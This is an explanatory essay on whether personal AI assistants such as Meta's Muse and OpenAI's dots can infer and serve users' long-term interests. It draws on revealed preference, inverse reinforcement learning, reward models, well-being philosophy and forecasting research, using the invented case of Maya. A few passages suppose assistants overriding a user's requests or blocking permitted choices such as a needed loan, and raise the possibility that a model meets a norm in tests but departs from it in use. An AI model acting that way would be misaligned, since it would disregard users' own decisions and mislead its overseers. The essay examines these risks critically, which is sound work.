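# Can AI systems infer a user's long-term interests and act on them? The limits of preference inference

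## What assistants promise, and how preferences are inferred from choices

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do or say. Economists built a theory of it in the 1930s based on what shoppers buy, and from about 2000 computer scientists turned it into a way for machines to learn goals by watching people. Its newest use is in personal assistants, programs with standing access to a user's messages, calendar and accounts that act for the user without waiting for instructions. Such an assistant needs some estimate of what its user wants, but the companies that sell these assistants also promise help with what matters to the user over months and years. Whether the estimate can support that promise depends on how it is made and on some assumptions that are easy to miss.

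### The promise in late 2026

Two launches in September 2026 brought such assistants to a wide audience. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released Muse on 8 September, at first only to adults in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Users message it much as they would a friend, and it can send emails, fill in forms, book travel and negotiate a bill. Meta (2026) says that once a user gives Muse a goal, it helps draw up a plan and then "advances the work on its own". One of the company's examples is a training plan that Muse adjusts as the rest of the user's life changes.

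OpenAI followed on 29 September with what it calls dots. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a dot as an always-on agent that keeps working between conversations. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do alone. Dots went first to subscribers on more expensive plans. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them worldwide to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

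Both products use a lot of personal data. Muse learns from its conversations with the user and from whichever apps the user connects, and Meta stresses that it can act on a detail the person mentioned once. In Meta's example, Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list and recalls which friends have dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. A dot uses past ChatGPT conversations to remember the user's preferences, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, and can connect to services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Drive. When it has no task, it does background research through the connected apps, during which it may read their contents but not change them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* notes that agents like these work best when people give them broad access to their data and accounts.

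Information an assistant has learned about someone can be hard to remove. Meta says people can tell Muse to forget specific things. A dot's owner can ask it not to use a piece of information, but Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that owners cannot yet delete individual memories and must delete the dot to clear what it has retained.

Companies promise assistants that do much more than run errands. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an essay the month before the launch that everyone will have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". OpenAI says of dots that "they learn what matters to you". Fidji Simo of OpenAI made a similar promise when introducing Pulse, an earlier feature that turned chats, email and calendar entries into a daily briefing. Simo argued that the real breakthrough would come when assistants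 "understand your goals and help you reach them" without a prompt. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo compared this to the human assistants of the wealthy, who know their employers' preferences and anticipate their needs.

Most of the examples are easier than that language suggests. OpenAI's list for everyday life includes a dot that detects an increase in an internet bill, and another that finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Almost nobody wants to pay more for the same broadband, so the assistant needs very little information about the person to get this right. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes a less clear case, a demonstration in which a dot detected from the calendar that the user was working through dinner and suggested food deliveries with prices. That is a good guess at what the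 person will order, but the calendar gives little indication of whether they would be better off going home.

### Predicting a choice and knowing what serves someone

The promise conflates two tasks, predicting what a user will choose and knowing what serves the user. These can differ greatly, as in the invented case of Maya, who works full time and has told her assistant that she wants to earn a nursing certificate. Over the next 30 evenings, the assistant has access to her laptop activity. She studies on 6 evenings and watches videos on 24.

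The first task is easy to score. A program that predicted videos every evening would have been right 24 times out of 30, or 80 per cent, without any information about nursing certificates. An assistant that acted on this prediction would line up a video for Maya at eight each night, which would mostly give her what she was about to pick anyway. The score doesn't measure her progress towards the certificate.

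A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, whether or not the higher-ranked option is good for them. Economists call a preference revealed when an observer infers it from a person's choices, and stated when the person reports it in answer to a question. Maya's stated preference is for the certificate, but the way she spends her evenings, taken at face value, reveals a preference for videos. A long-term interest is what serves a person over months and years, judged by a standard that somebody has to state, such as Maya's income, her health, or her own judgment at sixty.

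The other two terms come from machine learning. A reward function assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. A policy describes what the person does in every situation. Maya's policy would cover wet Tuesdays after a long shift, free Saturdays, and the night before an exam. An observer sees parts of the policy and tries to infer the reward function from them. Even an observer who inferred it perfectly would have only Maya's preferences, and would still have to say by what standard satisfying them is good for her.

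The difference also matters commercially, because an advertiser needs only the first task. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* notes that Meta earns most of its revenue from knowing what people want before they say so. Meta says that Muse doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, a commitment The Next Web describes as real but revocable.

### From shopping baskets to reward functions

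The economist Paul Samuelson laid the foundation for inferring preferences from choices in his 1938 paper *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Economists of the time explained purchases by utility, an inner quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. To avoid relying on it, Samuelson proposed a consistency test that uses only purchases and prices. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B is also affordable, they should never buy B when A is affordable. If the shopper passes, their purchases reveal a ranking of A over B. Later economists strengthened the test to cover longer chains of purchases, and showed that a shopper who passes the stronger version behaves as if maximising some utility function.

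The theory gives a ranking that reproduces a shopper's purchases, as if the shopper had followed it. Economists found it attractive because it made no claim about what goes on in the shopper's mind. The test doesn't show whether the purchases did the shopper any good. Inferring welfare from the ranking requires the further assumption that people choose what is best for them, which Samuelson's axiom doesn't contain.

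Sixty years later, computer scientists faced a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a programmer writes a reward function and the machine searches for the policy that collects the most reward. A good reward function is hard to write for anything subtle, such as driving well. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) reversed the procedure, starting with a skilled agent's behaviour and looking for the reward function it maximises. They showed that any candidate function must make the agent's action in every situation worth at least as much as every alternative, counting later rewards.

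Many reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal, including a useless one. If every reward is zero, all actions are equally good, so whatever the agent did was optimal. Ng and Russell recognised this and added tie-breaking rules. Among the reward functions that fit, their method picks one under which the observed actions beat the next-best actions by a wide margin, and it favours small rewards over large ones. These rules are reasonable, but they reflect a preference for certain kinds of explanation, and the behaviour itself doesn't support one fitting reward function over another.

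Maya's evenings raise a different problem. She had much the same choice between studying and watching videos every night, but she didn't always choose the same one. If she never made mistakes, she would do this only if she valued the two exactly equally, which would be an odd coincidence. An observer who assumes her choices are perfect therefore has to conclude that she is indifferent, even though she chose one four times as often as the other.

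### Letting people err

The usual repair is to assume that people pick the better option most of the time and err at random, less often when more is at stake. This is the noisy-rational model. For Maya's two options it takes the form

P(study) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kD))

where D is the value of studying minus the value of videos, and k is her reliability as a chooser. If D is zero the formula gives 50 per cent. If kD is 1 she studies on 73 per cent of evenings, and if it is 3, on 95 per cent. A negative D pushes the figure below one half. With k at zero she might as well toss a coin whatever the stakes, and as k grows she comes closer and closer to the perfect chooser of Ng and Russell.

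Economists had used formulas of this type for decades to model choices such as how people travel to work. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008), brought the idea to inverse reinforcement learning and gave an argument for it. The paper describes each path a person might take by its features, such as the miles of motorway and the number of turns on a drive. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average features of the paths people took. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond matching those averages. When the outcome of each action is certain, a path's probability under this distribution rises exponentially with its reward, and paths with equal rewards are equally likely. They tried the method on the recorded routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than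 100,000 miles, and used what it learned to predict routes.

Fitting the model is a matter of adjusting numbers until the expected behaviour matches the observed behaviour, and with Maya one can do it by hand. Start with D at zero. The formula then leads one to expect 15 evenings of study out of 30. She studied on 6, so D has to come down, and it stops where the expected count is 6 as well, at P(study) = 6/30 = 0.2. Rearranging the formula gives

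kD = ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39

The 30 evenings determine only the product of k and D. If k is 1, D is −1.39, and if k is 2, D is −0.69. Maya could be a rather unreliable chooser with a strong preference for videos, or a more reliable one with a mild preference, and the data would look the same.

The estimate of kD is also imprecise, because there are so few evenings. A conventional 95 per cent interval runs from about −2.3 to −0.5, which corresponds to studying on anything from 9 to 38 per cent of nights. Three hundred evenings at the same rate would narrow that range to between 16 and 25 per cent, but would not help separate k from D.

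The calculation also treats the evenings as alike and independent, which real evenings seldom are. The formula has a known flaw when there are more than two options. Suppose Maya installs a second video app that is just as good as the first. The model gives each option a weight of e raised to the power of k times its value. Here the weight is 1 for each app and 0.25 for studying. Before the new app, studying got 0.25 out of 1.25, or 20 per cent. Now it gets 0.25 out of 2.25, or 11 per cent. The model predicts that her studying will nearly halve because she has a second app for the same pastime, which is absurd. Economists know this flaw from an old example about buses that differ only in colour, and they fix it by grouping similar options first. The person who builds the model then has to decide which options count as similar.

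Companies use the same formula to train modern chatbots. A company shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It then trains a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score, on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))). This is Maya's formula with k set to 1 and scores in place of values. The training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

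Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) used this scheme in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's judgements of short video clips. To allow for inattentive raters, they assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random, whatever the clips contained. Without this small correction, the formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is much better than the other, but they sometimes press the wrong button even then.

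So an assistant that learns from what Maya does and one that learns from how she rates its answers both treat each choice as a noisy reading of a stable set of values. Her ratings might still be better evidence than how she spends her evenings, but that would be because she gives them in a calmer moment or answers a more pointed question, not because of the formula.

### Two ordinary kinds of ambiguity

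Several reward functions can thus fit the same behaviour, and how much this matters depends on why they fit. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) sorted the reasons into two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

One kind of ambiguity comes from rescaling. Doubling every number in a person's reward function, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the best action in any situation. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity, and the trade-off between k and D is an example. Videos rank above studying whether k is 1 and D is −1.39 or k is 2 and D is −0.69. Forecasts of her next 30 evenings depend on the product of k and D, so both versions predict 6 evenings of study, give or take about 2. The ambiguity is harmless for ranking her options or forecasting these choices, just as one can tell which of two rooms is warmer without knowing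 whether the thermometer reads in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Money can supply the missing unit. Suppose someone offered Maya $10 for each evening of study, and she then studied on half of them. At 50 per cent the two options are worth the same to her, so without the payment videos were worth $10 more than studying. Reliability, k, is then 1.39 divided by 10, or about 0.14 per dollar. The scale can stay unknown when advising Maya alone. It becomes a problem when somebody wants to weigh her gain against another person's loss, as in a household that shares one assistant, because $10 may mean much more to one of them than to the other.

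The other reason is that the observer has seen too few situations, which Amin and Singh call experimental ambiguity. All of Maya's 30 evenings came after a day's work. With k as 1 throughout, one reward function that fits these evenings puts studying 1.39 below videos at all times, because she finds the material dull. Another puts it 1.39 below when she is tired and 1.39 above when she is rested. Both make the same predictions for weekday evenings, so observing three hundred more would not distinguish them. Their predictions differ for free Saturday mornings. Over ten such mornings, Maya would be expected to study on about 2 under the first function and about 8 under the second. If she studies on 8, the odds shift towards the second by a factor of 4 to the power of 6, or 4,096.

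Observing more choices resolves this ambiguity if they are made in new situations. Amin and Singh showed that if an experimenter has enough freedom to choose the environments in which an agent is observed, a modest number of well-chosen environments will determine the reward function up to rescaling. An assistant has a little of this freedom, since it could suggest a Saturday session or a study group and see what Maya does. But her working week limits what she can try, and some of the most informative situations, such as a year without money worries, may never come up. An assistant that settled on the first reward function would help her drop the course, while one that settled on the second should clear her Saturdays.

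Both remedies assume the noisy-rational model, in which a person's errors are random and she tends to choose what she values. If nobody knows how Maya's choices depart from her values, the ambiguity is of a different and much worse kind, and observing her choices on Saturday mornings won't resolve it.

A correct reward function would be only part of what Muse and dots promise. Someone has to choose a standard for judging whether Maya's long-term interests are served, and find a way to tell her preferences from her mistakes in her clicks, purchases and answers to questions. They then have to test the resulting estimate against the preferences in her own history and against what real people go on to choose. Each evening, the assistant has to decide whether to act, ask or leave her alone, without changing what she wants into something easier to satisfy. Months later, someone would have to check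 whether Maya is better off.

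## Deciding what counts as a person's long-term interest

An assistant that acts without instructions relies on some answer, perhaps an unwritten one, to the philosophical question of what makes a life go well for the person living it. If the assistant queues a video for Maya at eight each evening, its designers have in effect treated her recent choices as the measure of what is good for her. If it locks the video site until she has studied, they have used some other measure. Philosophers have proposed several measures, which would have the assistant do different things for Maya.

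### Wants, better-informed wants and second thoughts

The least intrusive standard is to give people what they currently want, which keeps a company's engineers from deciding how their customers should live. But Maya currently wants both the certificate and the videos, and the standard gives no way to rank the want she reports against the one she acts on. It also fails when a want rests on a mistake. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) describes a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of poison, thinking it is water. A defender can reply that this person really wants water, and wants the glass only as a means to it. That reply doesn't help with a case in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009), in which a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She wants the marriage for its own sake, but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that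 it would fail.

Such cases suggest correcting a want before satisfying it. Peter Railton proposed the best-known way of doing so in 1986. On his account, what is good for Maya is whatever an informed version of her would want the actual Maya to want. The informed Maya has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. The account doesn't use what she wants for herself, because her needs differ from the actual Maya's. She already knows the whole nursing syllabus, so she has no need to study, but she can see that the actual Maya does.

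An assistant could supply some of this information, such as pass rates, starting pay, shift patterns and an estimate of how many evenings the course will take. It would have more trouble describing what ten years on a ward, or in Maya's current job, would be like. Connie Rosati and David Sobel both criticized Railton's proposal on this point.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questioned whether one person could appreciate all her possible lives from a single point of view. Appreciating the life of an intensive-care nurse as the nurse does takes a certain temperament and years of habit, and these may leave a person unable to appreciate the life of a film editor as the editor does. Rosati also questioned the authority of a fully informed self. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Information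 changes people, and if full information gave Maya quite different concerns, it isn't obvious why the actual Maya should defer to that version of herself.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) concludes that defining a person's good as what she would want if fully informed is unworkable. A 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, sets out the argument step by step. Sobel claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, but living one life also colours her view of the next. The best remaining arrangement is for her to live each life in turn, forget it before starting another, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive her mad. Even if it didn't, her outlook shifts over time, so there would be a different informed version of her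 for each year of her life, and they might disagree. Sobel also worried that someone who had known near-perfect lives might judge the actual person better off dead.

Some of these objections weaken if the standard is lower. *Against utilitarianism*, another post on the forum, traces Sobel's argument to the premise that the informed judge must never err. People compare lives imperfectly all the time, and an assistant that was right more often than its user would already be useful. Mark Murphy made the related point that a theory requiring only relevant information might escape both critics' objections. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, suggests handling the disagreement between the informed Mayas with a parliament in which simulated versions of the person vote and trade. A commenter on that post casts doubt on Sobel's starting point, observing that a version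 of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and that this is no reason to give him any. Living a life can therefore distort a person's judgement of it as well as inform it.

David Enoch raised a more basic difficulty, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*. People check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If wants make things good, rather than detect what is good, there seems to be no reason to correct them. One answer is that people want things as they believe them to be. The woman in Sobel's example wants the happy marriage she imagines, and correcting her beliefs shows that it isn't available. This answer works well for correcting false beliefs, but it gives less support to changes in a person's character, which Rosati thought full information would bring.

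Harry Frankfurt's work on free will points to a standard that needs less information. In a 1971 paper, he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, or desires about desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it. By this standard, an assistant would act on the desires a person endorses on reflection. If Maya watches videos but wishes she didn't want to, it should help her study. If she has thought about it and is content to rest after work, it should let her watch, even though her behavior over the 30 evenings is the same in both cases.

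Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that being higher-order doesn't give it authority over other desires. For example, Maya may wish she felt like studying because her mother was a nurse, and resent that wish. Frankfurt replied in later work that what counts is whether a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly, without a further urge to reconsider. That rules out the resented wish, but it gives an assistant little to act on when people are of two minds, and they are probably the ones who most want help.

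### Happiness and lists of goods

The other two standards don't start from what a person wants. One of them measures a life by how happy it is over time. Suppose Maya rates her mood at 5 out of 10 on evenings when she studies and 7 when she watches videos, and the course needs 200 evenings of study. Earning the certificate then lowers her total by 400 points. If the better job raises her daily rating by half a point, she makes up the loss in 800 days, a little over two years. If it raises her rating by a tenth of a point, that takes 4,000 days, or about 11 years. The advice depends on the size of that increase, which nobody knows in advance.

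In 1974, Robert Nozick gave the standard objection to the view that a person's interests depend only on their experiences. He imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked, and he expected most of them to refuse it because they care about doing things as well as feeling as if they had done them. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested whether this explains the refusal by asking people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave for real life. Close to half preferred to stay, which suggests that people resist plugging in partly because they don't want to give up the life they have. About half wanted to leave, so the objection still holds in a weaker form.

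The last standard is a list of goods that count whatever a person wants, such as health, knowledge, friendship and control over one's own life. With such a list, an assistant can raise matters that the person's wants don't cover, for example that Maya hasn't seen a friend in five weeks. But the list provides no way to weigh one good against another, such as evenings with friends against a certificate. A more common objection is that it imposes somebody else's values. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind this objection, that the ends by which one judges a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. Martha Nussbaum responds by listing capabilities. On this approach, a society or an assistant should ensure that Maya *can* study and see friends, and leave it to her whether she does.

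### Why people cannot simply say

Maya knows more about herself than anyone else does, and most of the standards above give weight to her own judgement. But asking her may not settle the question, because psychologists have found several ways in which such judgements go wrong, although critics have disputed some of the findings.

In a 1998 paper, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors at a Texas university how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing tenure, a permanent academic post. On a seven-point scale, the professors expected to be about two and a half points happier over the first five years if they won tenure than if they lost it. Among colleagues who had already been through the decision, winners were about half a point happier than losers. The two groups were different people, so the study didn't directly check anyone's forecast,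 but Gilbert, Wilson and others found the same pattern for break-ups and elections.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the wording of the questions produced much of the error. Researchers had asked people how they would feel if an event happened, and later how they felt in general. People took the first question to be about the event. When Levine and colleagues asked about the event both times, forecasts were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw, and the two sides have not agreed on its size. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed earlier studies in 2012 and found that people who forecast feeling worse than others did also tended to feel worse. Maya's expectation that she will enjoy nursing more than office work is therefore some evidence of what she will enjoy, but her estimate of how much happier it will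 make her, such as the half point in the calculation above, is probably too high.

People also choose differently for next week and for now. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later. The options were apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. Half of the employees chose after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, some would receive the snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon, making four groups of 50. A week later the researchers returned with plenty of every snack and, without mentioning the earlier choice, told people to take whatever they liked.

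Employees' hunger when they chose a snack affected what they picked for the following week. Among people due to get the snack in the late afternoon, 78 per cent of those who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, against 56 per cent of those who had just eaten. For delivery after lunch, the figures were 44 and 26 per cent. The change was larger a week later, when the snacks arrived. Of the 99 employees who had asked for fruit, roughly 70 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

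Many of the people who switched were as hungry when they chose in advance as when they ate, so they could predict their later appetite from their current one. Read and van Leeuwen therefore don't call the switch a forecasting error. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, knowing how strong the craving is. Economists model the pattern as present bias, an extra weight on immediate pleasures. The model describes both choices but doesn't show which one serves the person better. Some employees may also have asked for an apple partly to look sensible in front of a stranger.

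Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger (2020) found a gap between advance and immediate choices outside the office as well. In their home grocery delivery experiments in Chicago and Los Angeles, people chose less healthy food on the spot than in advance. When offered a chance to lock in their advance choice, about half accepted. The people whose choices shifted most were less likely to accept, so an assistant that waits for people to ask for help with self-control may miss those who need it most.

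The third kind of error concerns change over decades. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reported that people of every age think they have nearly finished changing. The study measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. People of a given age consistently predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered. In one study, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see, today, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

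Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that comparing predicted change with past change relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Harris and Busseri (2019) therefore used a long-running American survey that had asked people to predict their life satisfaction and then measured it about ten years later. They found that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, answered that averages understate individual change, because one person's rise cancels another's fall. They reanalysed data from 3,909 people in the survey and found that life satisfaction changed by 0.15 of a point more than people had predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, stood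 by their original conclusion.

There is also a statistical reason to doubt the reanalysis. Suppose Maya's life satisfaction is 7 and is equally likely to be 6 or 8 in ten years. Her best single forecast is 7, so she predicts no change, but her satisfaction will change by a whole point. She would seem to underestimate change even though she made no mistake. This effect could easily produce a gap of 0.15. The survey is therefore weak evidence of an illusion, but it clearly shows that individuals' satisfaction changes a good deal over ten years. An assistant that records what matters to Maya when she is 28 should expect some of it to be out of date when she is 38, whether or not she does.

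### When the person changes

Even if Maya could forecast perfectly, it would be unclear which of her preferences to serve, because some depend on circumstances she didn't choose and others will form only if she takes a particular path.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines the first problem, which is that people often stop wanting what they can't have without noticing that this is why. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum drew attention to people in lasting poverty who report being content with very little. If Maya's employer moves her to rotating shifts that rule out evening classes, and two months later she says that nursing was never really for her, an assistant that goes by current preferences will delete the goal. It would do better to note when she changed her mind and mention the course again if her shifts return to normal. If she then wants to take it, she had lost interest only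 because of her schedule.

Not every adjusted preference is sour grapes, however. Elster distinguished adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, which he thought could be sensible. Elizabeth Barnes has objected to treating disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation, because outsiders are often wrong about how good those lives are. Her objection applies especially to software, because a program that overrules people's contentment whenever their options are narrow would overrule poor and disabled users more often than anyone else.

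L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with choices that give people new preferences. Her main example is having a first child. People can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and it changes what they care about, so they can't follow the usual advice to compare the expected value of the two outcomes. Maya's first year on a ward might be similar. She could ask nurses about theirs, or an assistant could collect reports from thousands of them, and there is evidence that this works. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) found that women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date more accurately from one earlier woman's rating of the man than from his photograph and profile. The rating roughly halved the error.

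Paul argues that people who rely on such reports give up something important, which is choosing their own future from their own point of view. She suggests that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Others, including Richard Pettigrew, think this is an ordinary decision under uncertainty, in which Maya can assign probabilities to how much she might come to value nursing. The dispute matters less if a person can try the experience on a small scale. An assistant that finds Maya a chance to shadow a nurse for a day gives her better information than a survey would and leaves the decision to her.

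It is also unclear whose preferences should count once a person has changed. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the memories, intentions and traits connecting a person to their later self can fade, so the connection is a matter of degree. In one of his examples, a young Russian nobleman plans to give his inheritance to the peasants when he receives it, but fears he will lose his ideals. He puts the plan in a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, whatever his older self says. An assistant that held Maya to a pledge she made at 28 would be in the wife's position, and it isn't clear that the 28-year-old's preferences should take priority.

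Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes giving a weight to each of a person's selves at different times and choosing the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose that today's Maya prefers dropping the course by 2 units, while the nurse she would be in five years prefers having continued by 3. Continuing wins if the nurse's weight is above 40 per cent, since 0.4 × 3 equals 0.6 × 2. But Maya's behaviour doesn't determine the weights or how to compare the strength of the two selves' preferences, the same problem that arises between people in a shared household. The choice also affects which future self exists. If Maya drops the course, she never becomes the nurse, and in five years she may be glad that she learned to edit videos. An assistant that influenced her choice would have helped decide which of these two selves she became.

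### Whether true preferences lie beneath biased choices

Economists faced the same questions when judging policies. They had traditionally treated choices as evidence of welfare, but experiments like the one with the snacks showed that choices depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as timing or the order of items on a menu. They needed a method that didn't assume every choice serves the chooser.

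In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method for judging from a person's choices which options are better for them. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. These are details of the choice that shouldn't affect its value. Where the choices conflict, the method doesn't rank the options. An analyst may discard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options, for instance by misreading a label.

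The method ranks fruit against junk food for the roughly 125 employees who made the same kind of snack choice twice. It gives no ranking for the 75 or so who switched, although they are the ones for whom the advice would matter. It can't rank Maya's options for her evenings either, because she sometimes studies and sometimes doesn't. To get a ranking, one has to discard one set of her choices, perhaps on the ground that she is too tired to think in the evening. Even if she is tired, whether that disqualifies the choice is a judgement, since a person can reasonably want rest *because* she is tired.

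In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that behavioural economists, including Bernheim and Rangel, mistakenly picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. On this view, removing the errors would leave the person's true preferences. Infante and colleagues found no psychological evidence for this inner agent. Their example was a cafeteria customer who buys cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Even with perfect attention, memory and self-control, he could still fancy the cake more when he sees it first. This would not be illogical, so there may be no hidden ranking to recover.

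Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that one can correct people's errors without believing in an inner agent. If a diner would choose differently on learning that a dish contains something she is allergic to, we can correct her choice without a theory of her true self. He seems right about such cases. Bernheim and Rangel's method is also more cautious than the criticism suggests, since it works from choices and accepts gaps in the ranking. But Infante and colleagues' criticism is hard to answer when the alleged error isn't a false belief. Maya isn't missing a fact that would settle whether her evening self or her Sunday self is right. Sugden thinks economists should stop looking for the true preference and give people more opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want.

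### Norms for the assistant's role

If preferences shift, conflict and sometimes don't exist until somebody asks, the standard for a person's long-term interest can come from the assistant's job instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for this at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the usual approach preferentist because it assumes that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, and that a well-designed system should act to satisfy them. They accept this approach for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are happy to trade price against quality, but reject it for an assistant that helps one person across all of life for years.

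The paper considers informed preferences, much as Railton did, and finds that they solve only part of the problem. When preferences change through learning, an assistant can aim at what users would want if they knew more or thought harder. This approach gives no guidance when people change through drift, a deliberate decision or an oppressive environment, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old. An assistant that serves current preferences may also shift them in the process. Adding up a person's selves over time, as Pettigrew does, requires deciding how much weight each self gets and, in the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, overlooks the practical unity that makes someone a single person.

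Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers align an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, and it avoids carrying preferences over from one context to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is best. It gives the user's values priority over passing requests where the two conflict, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. They think companies already do part of this, because the raters who compare a chatbot's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which is a judgement about how well it meets a norm rather than a report of what the rater wants in life.

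For Maya, this would mean an assistant that knows about the certificate, notices the 24 evenings of videos, and perhaps asks on a Sunday whether she would like help protecting some time, but leaves the decision to her. This seems close to what a good human assistant would do, and it avoids most of the puzzles about informed and future selves. The weak point is the third norm, which requires the assistant to put her values before her requests. Someone has to work out what her values are and when a request conflicts with them, which brings back much of the problem of inferring what she wants. Neutrality also works better for an assistant that waits to be asked, because one that runs between conversations has to choose which of Maya's evenings to interrupt, if any.

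Later work has mostly extended the proposal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds on the claim that preferences are only proxies for values, norms and reasons. It adds that training fixes preferences as they were when the company collected its data, while users and the world keep changing. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) reports that Edelman and colleagues (2025) propose "thick" models of value, which record why a value deserves to be a norm, because a bare preference may come from addiction or manipulation.

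Li also reports findings that pose a problem for the role-based approach. Khan and colleagues (2025) found that the results of surveys measuring language models' cultural values depended heavily on how the researchers ran them. Rozen and colleagues (2024) got coherent values from models only after telling them to play a described person. If a model's values are that unsteady, training it on the ideal of an assistant may produce a model that fits the ideal in tests but departs from it when Maya uses it in her kitchen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also leave open who sets the norms. They want everyone affected to negotiate them, but at present the companies write them, and those companies gain when people use their products more.

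### Clear cases

A practical designer might argue that an assistant could start with cases like ruinous debt, which we can see is bad for people without a theory of the good life.

Suppose Maya needs $500 for a car repair and is about to take a payday loan, which costs $15 per $100 every two weeks. If she renews it for 20 weeks, she pays $750 in fees and still owes the $500. A credit union would lend her the same amount over the same period at 18 per cent a year, for about $35 in interest. The credit union loan is better for her by every standard. She wants to keep her money, would still want to if she knew more, and has no second thoughts about wanting to. Saving $715 is unlikely to make her less happy, and the money would help with anything on a list of goods.

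The agreement depends on the credit union's cheaper loan, though, not on the debt itself. If Maya had no cheaper lender and would lose her job without the car, an expensive loan may be her best option. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott et al., 2022) found that experienced payday borrowers in Indiana predicted fairly accurately how likely they were to borrow again, and that many would have paid for an incentive to avoid it. The paper estimates that limits on repeat borrowing might help such people, while a ban on the loans would leave them worse off. An assistant with a rule against ruinous debt would also stop Maya from borrowing to fly to her father's funeral, even if she knew exactly what the loan would cost and would never regret it.

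So the reply is correct only when one option is at least as good as the others on every standard that a reasonable person might hold. Overpaying for broadband is such a case, and so are many of the errands that companies use to advertise their assistants. Designers who limited an assistant to these cases would do little harm, but they would have to stop claiming that it understands what matters to the user, since Maya's evenings are not among them.

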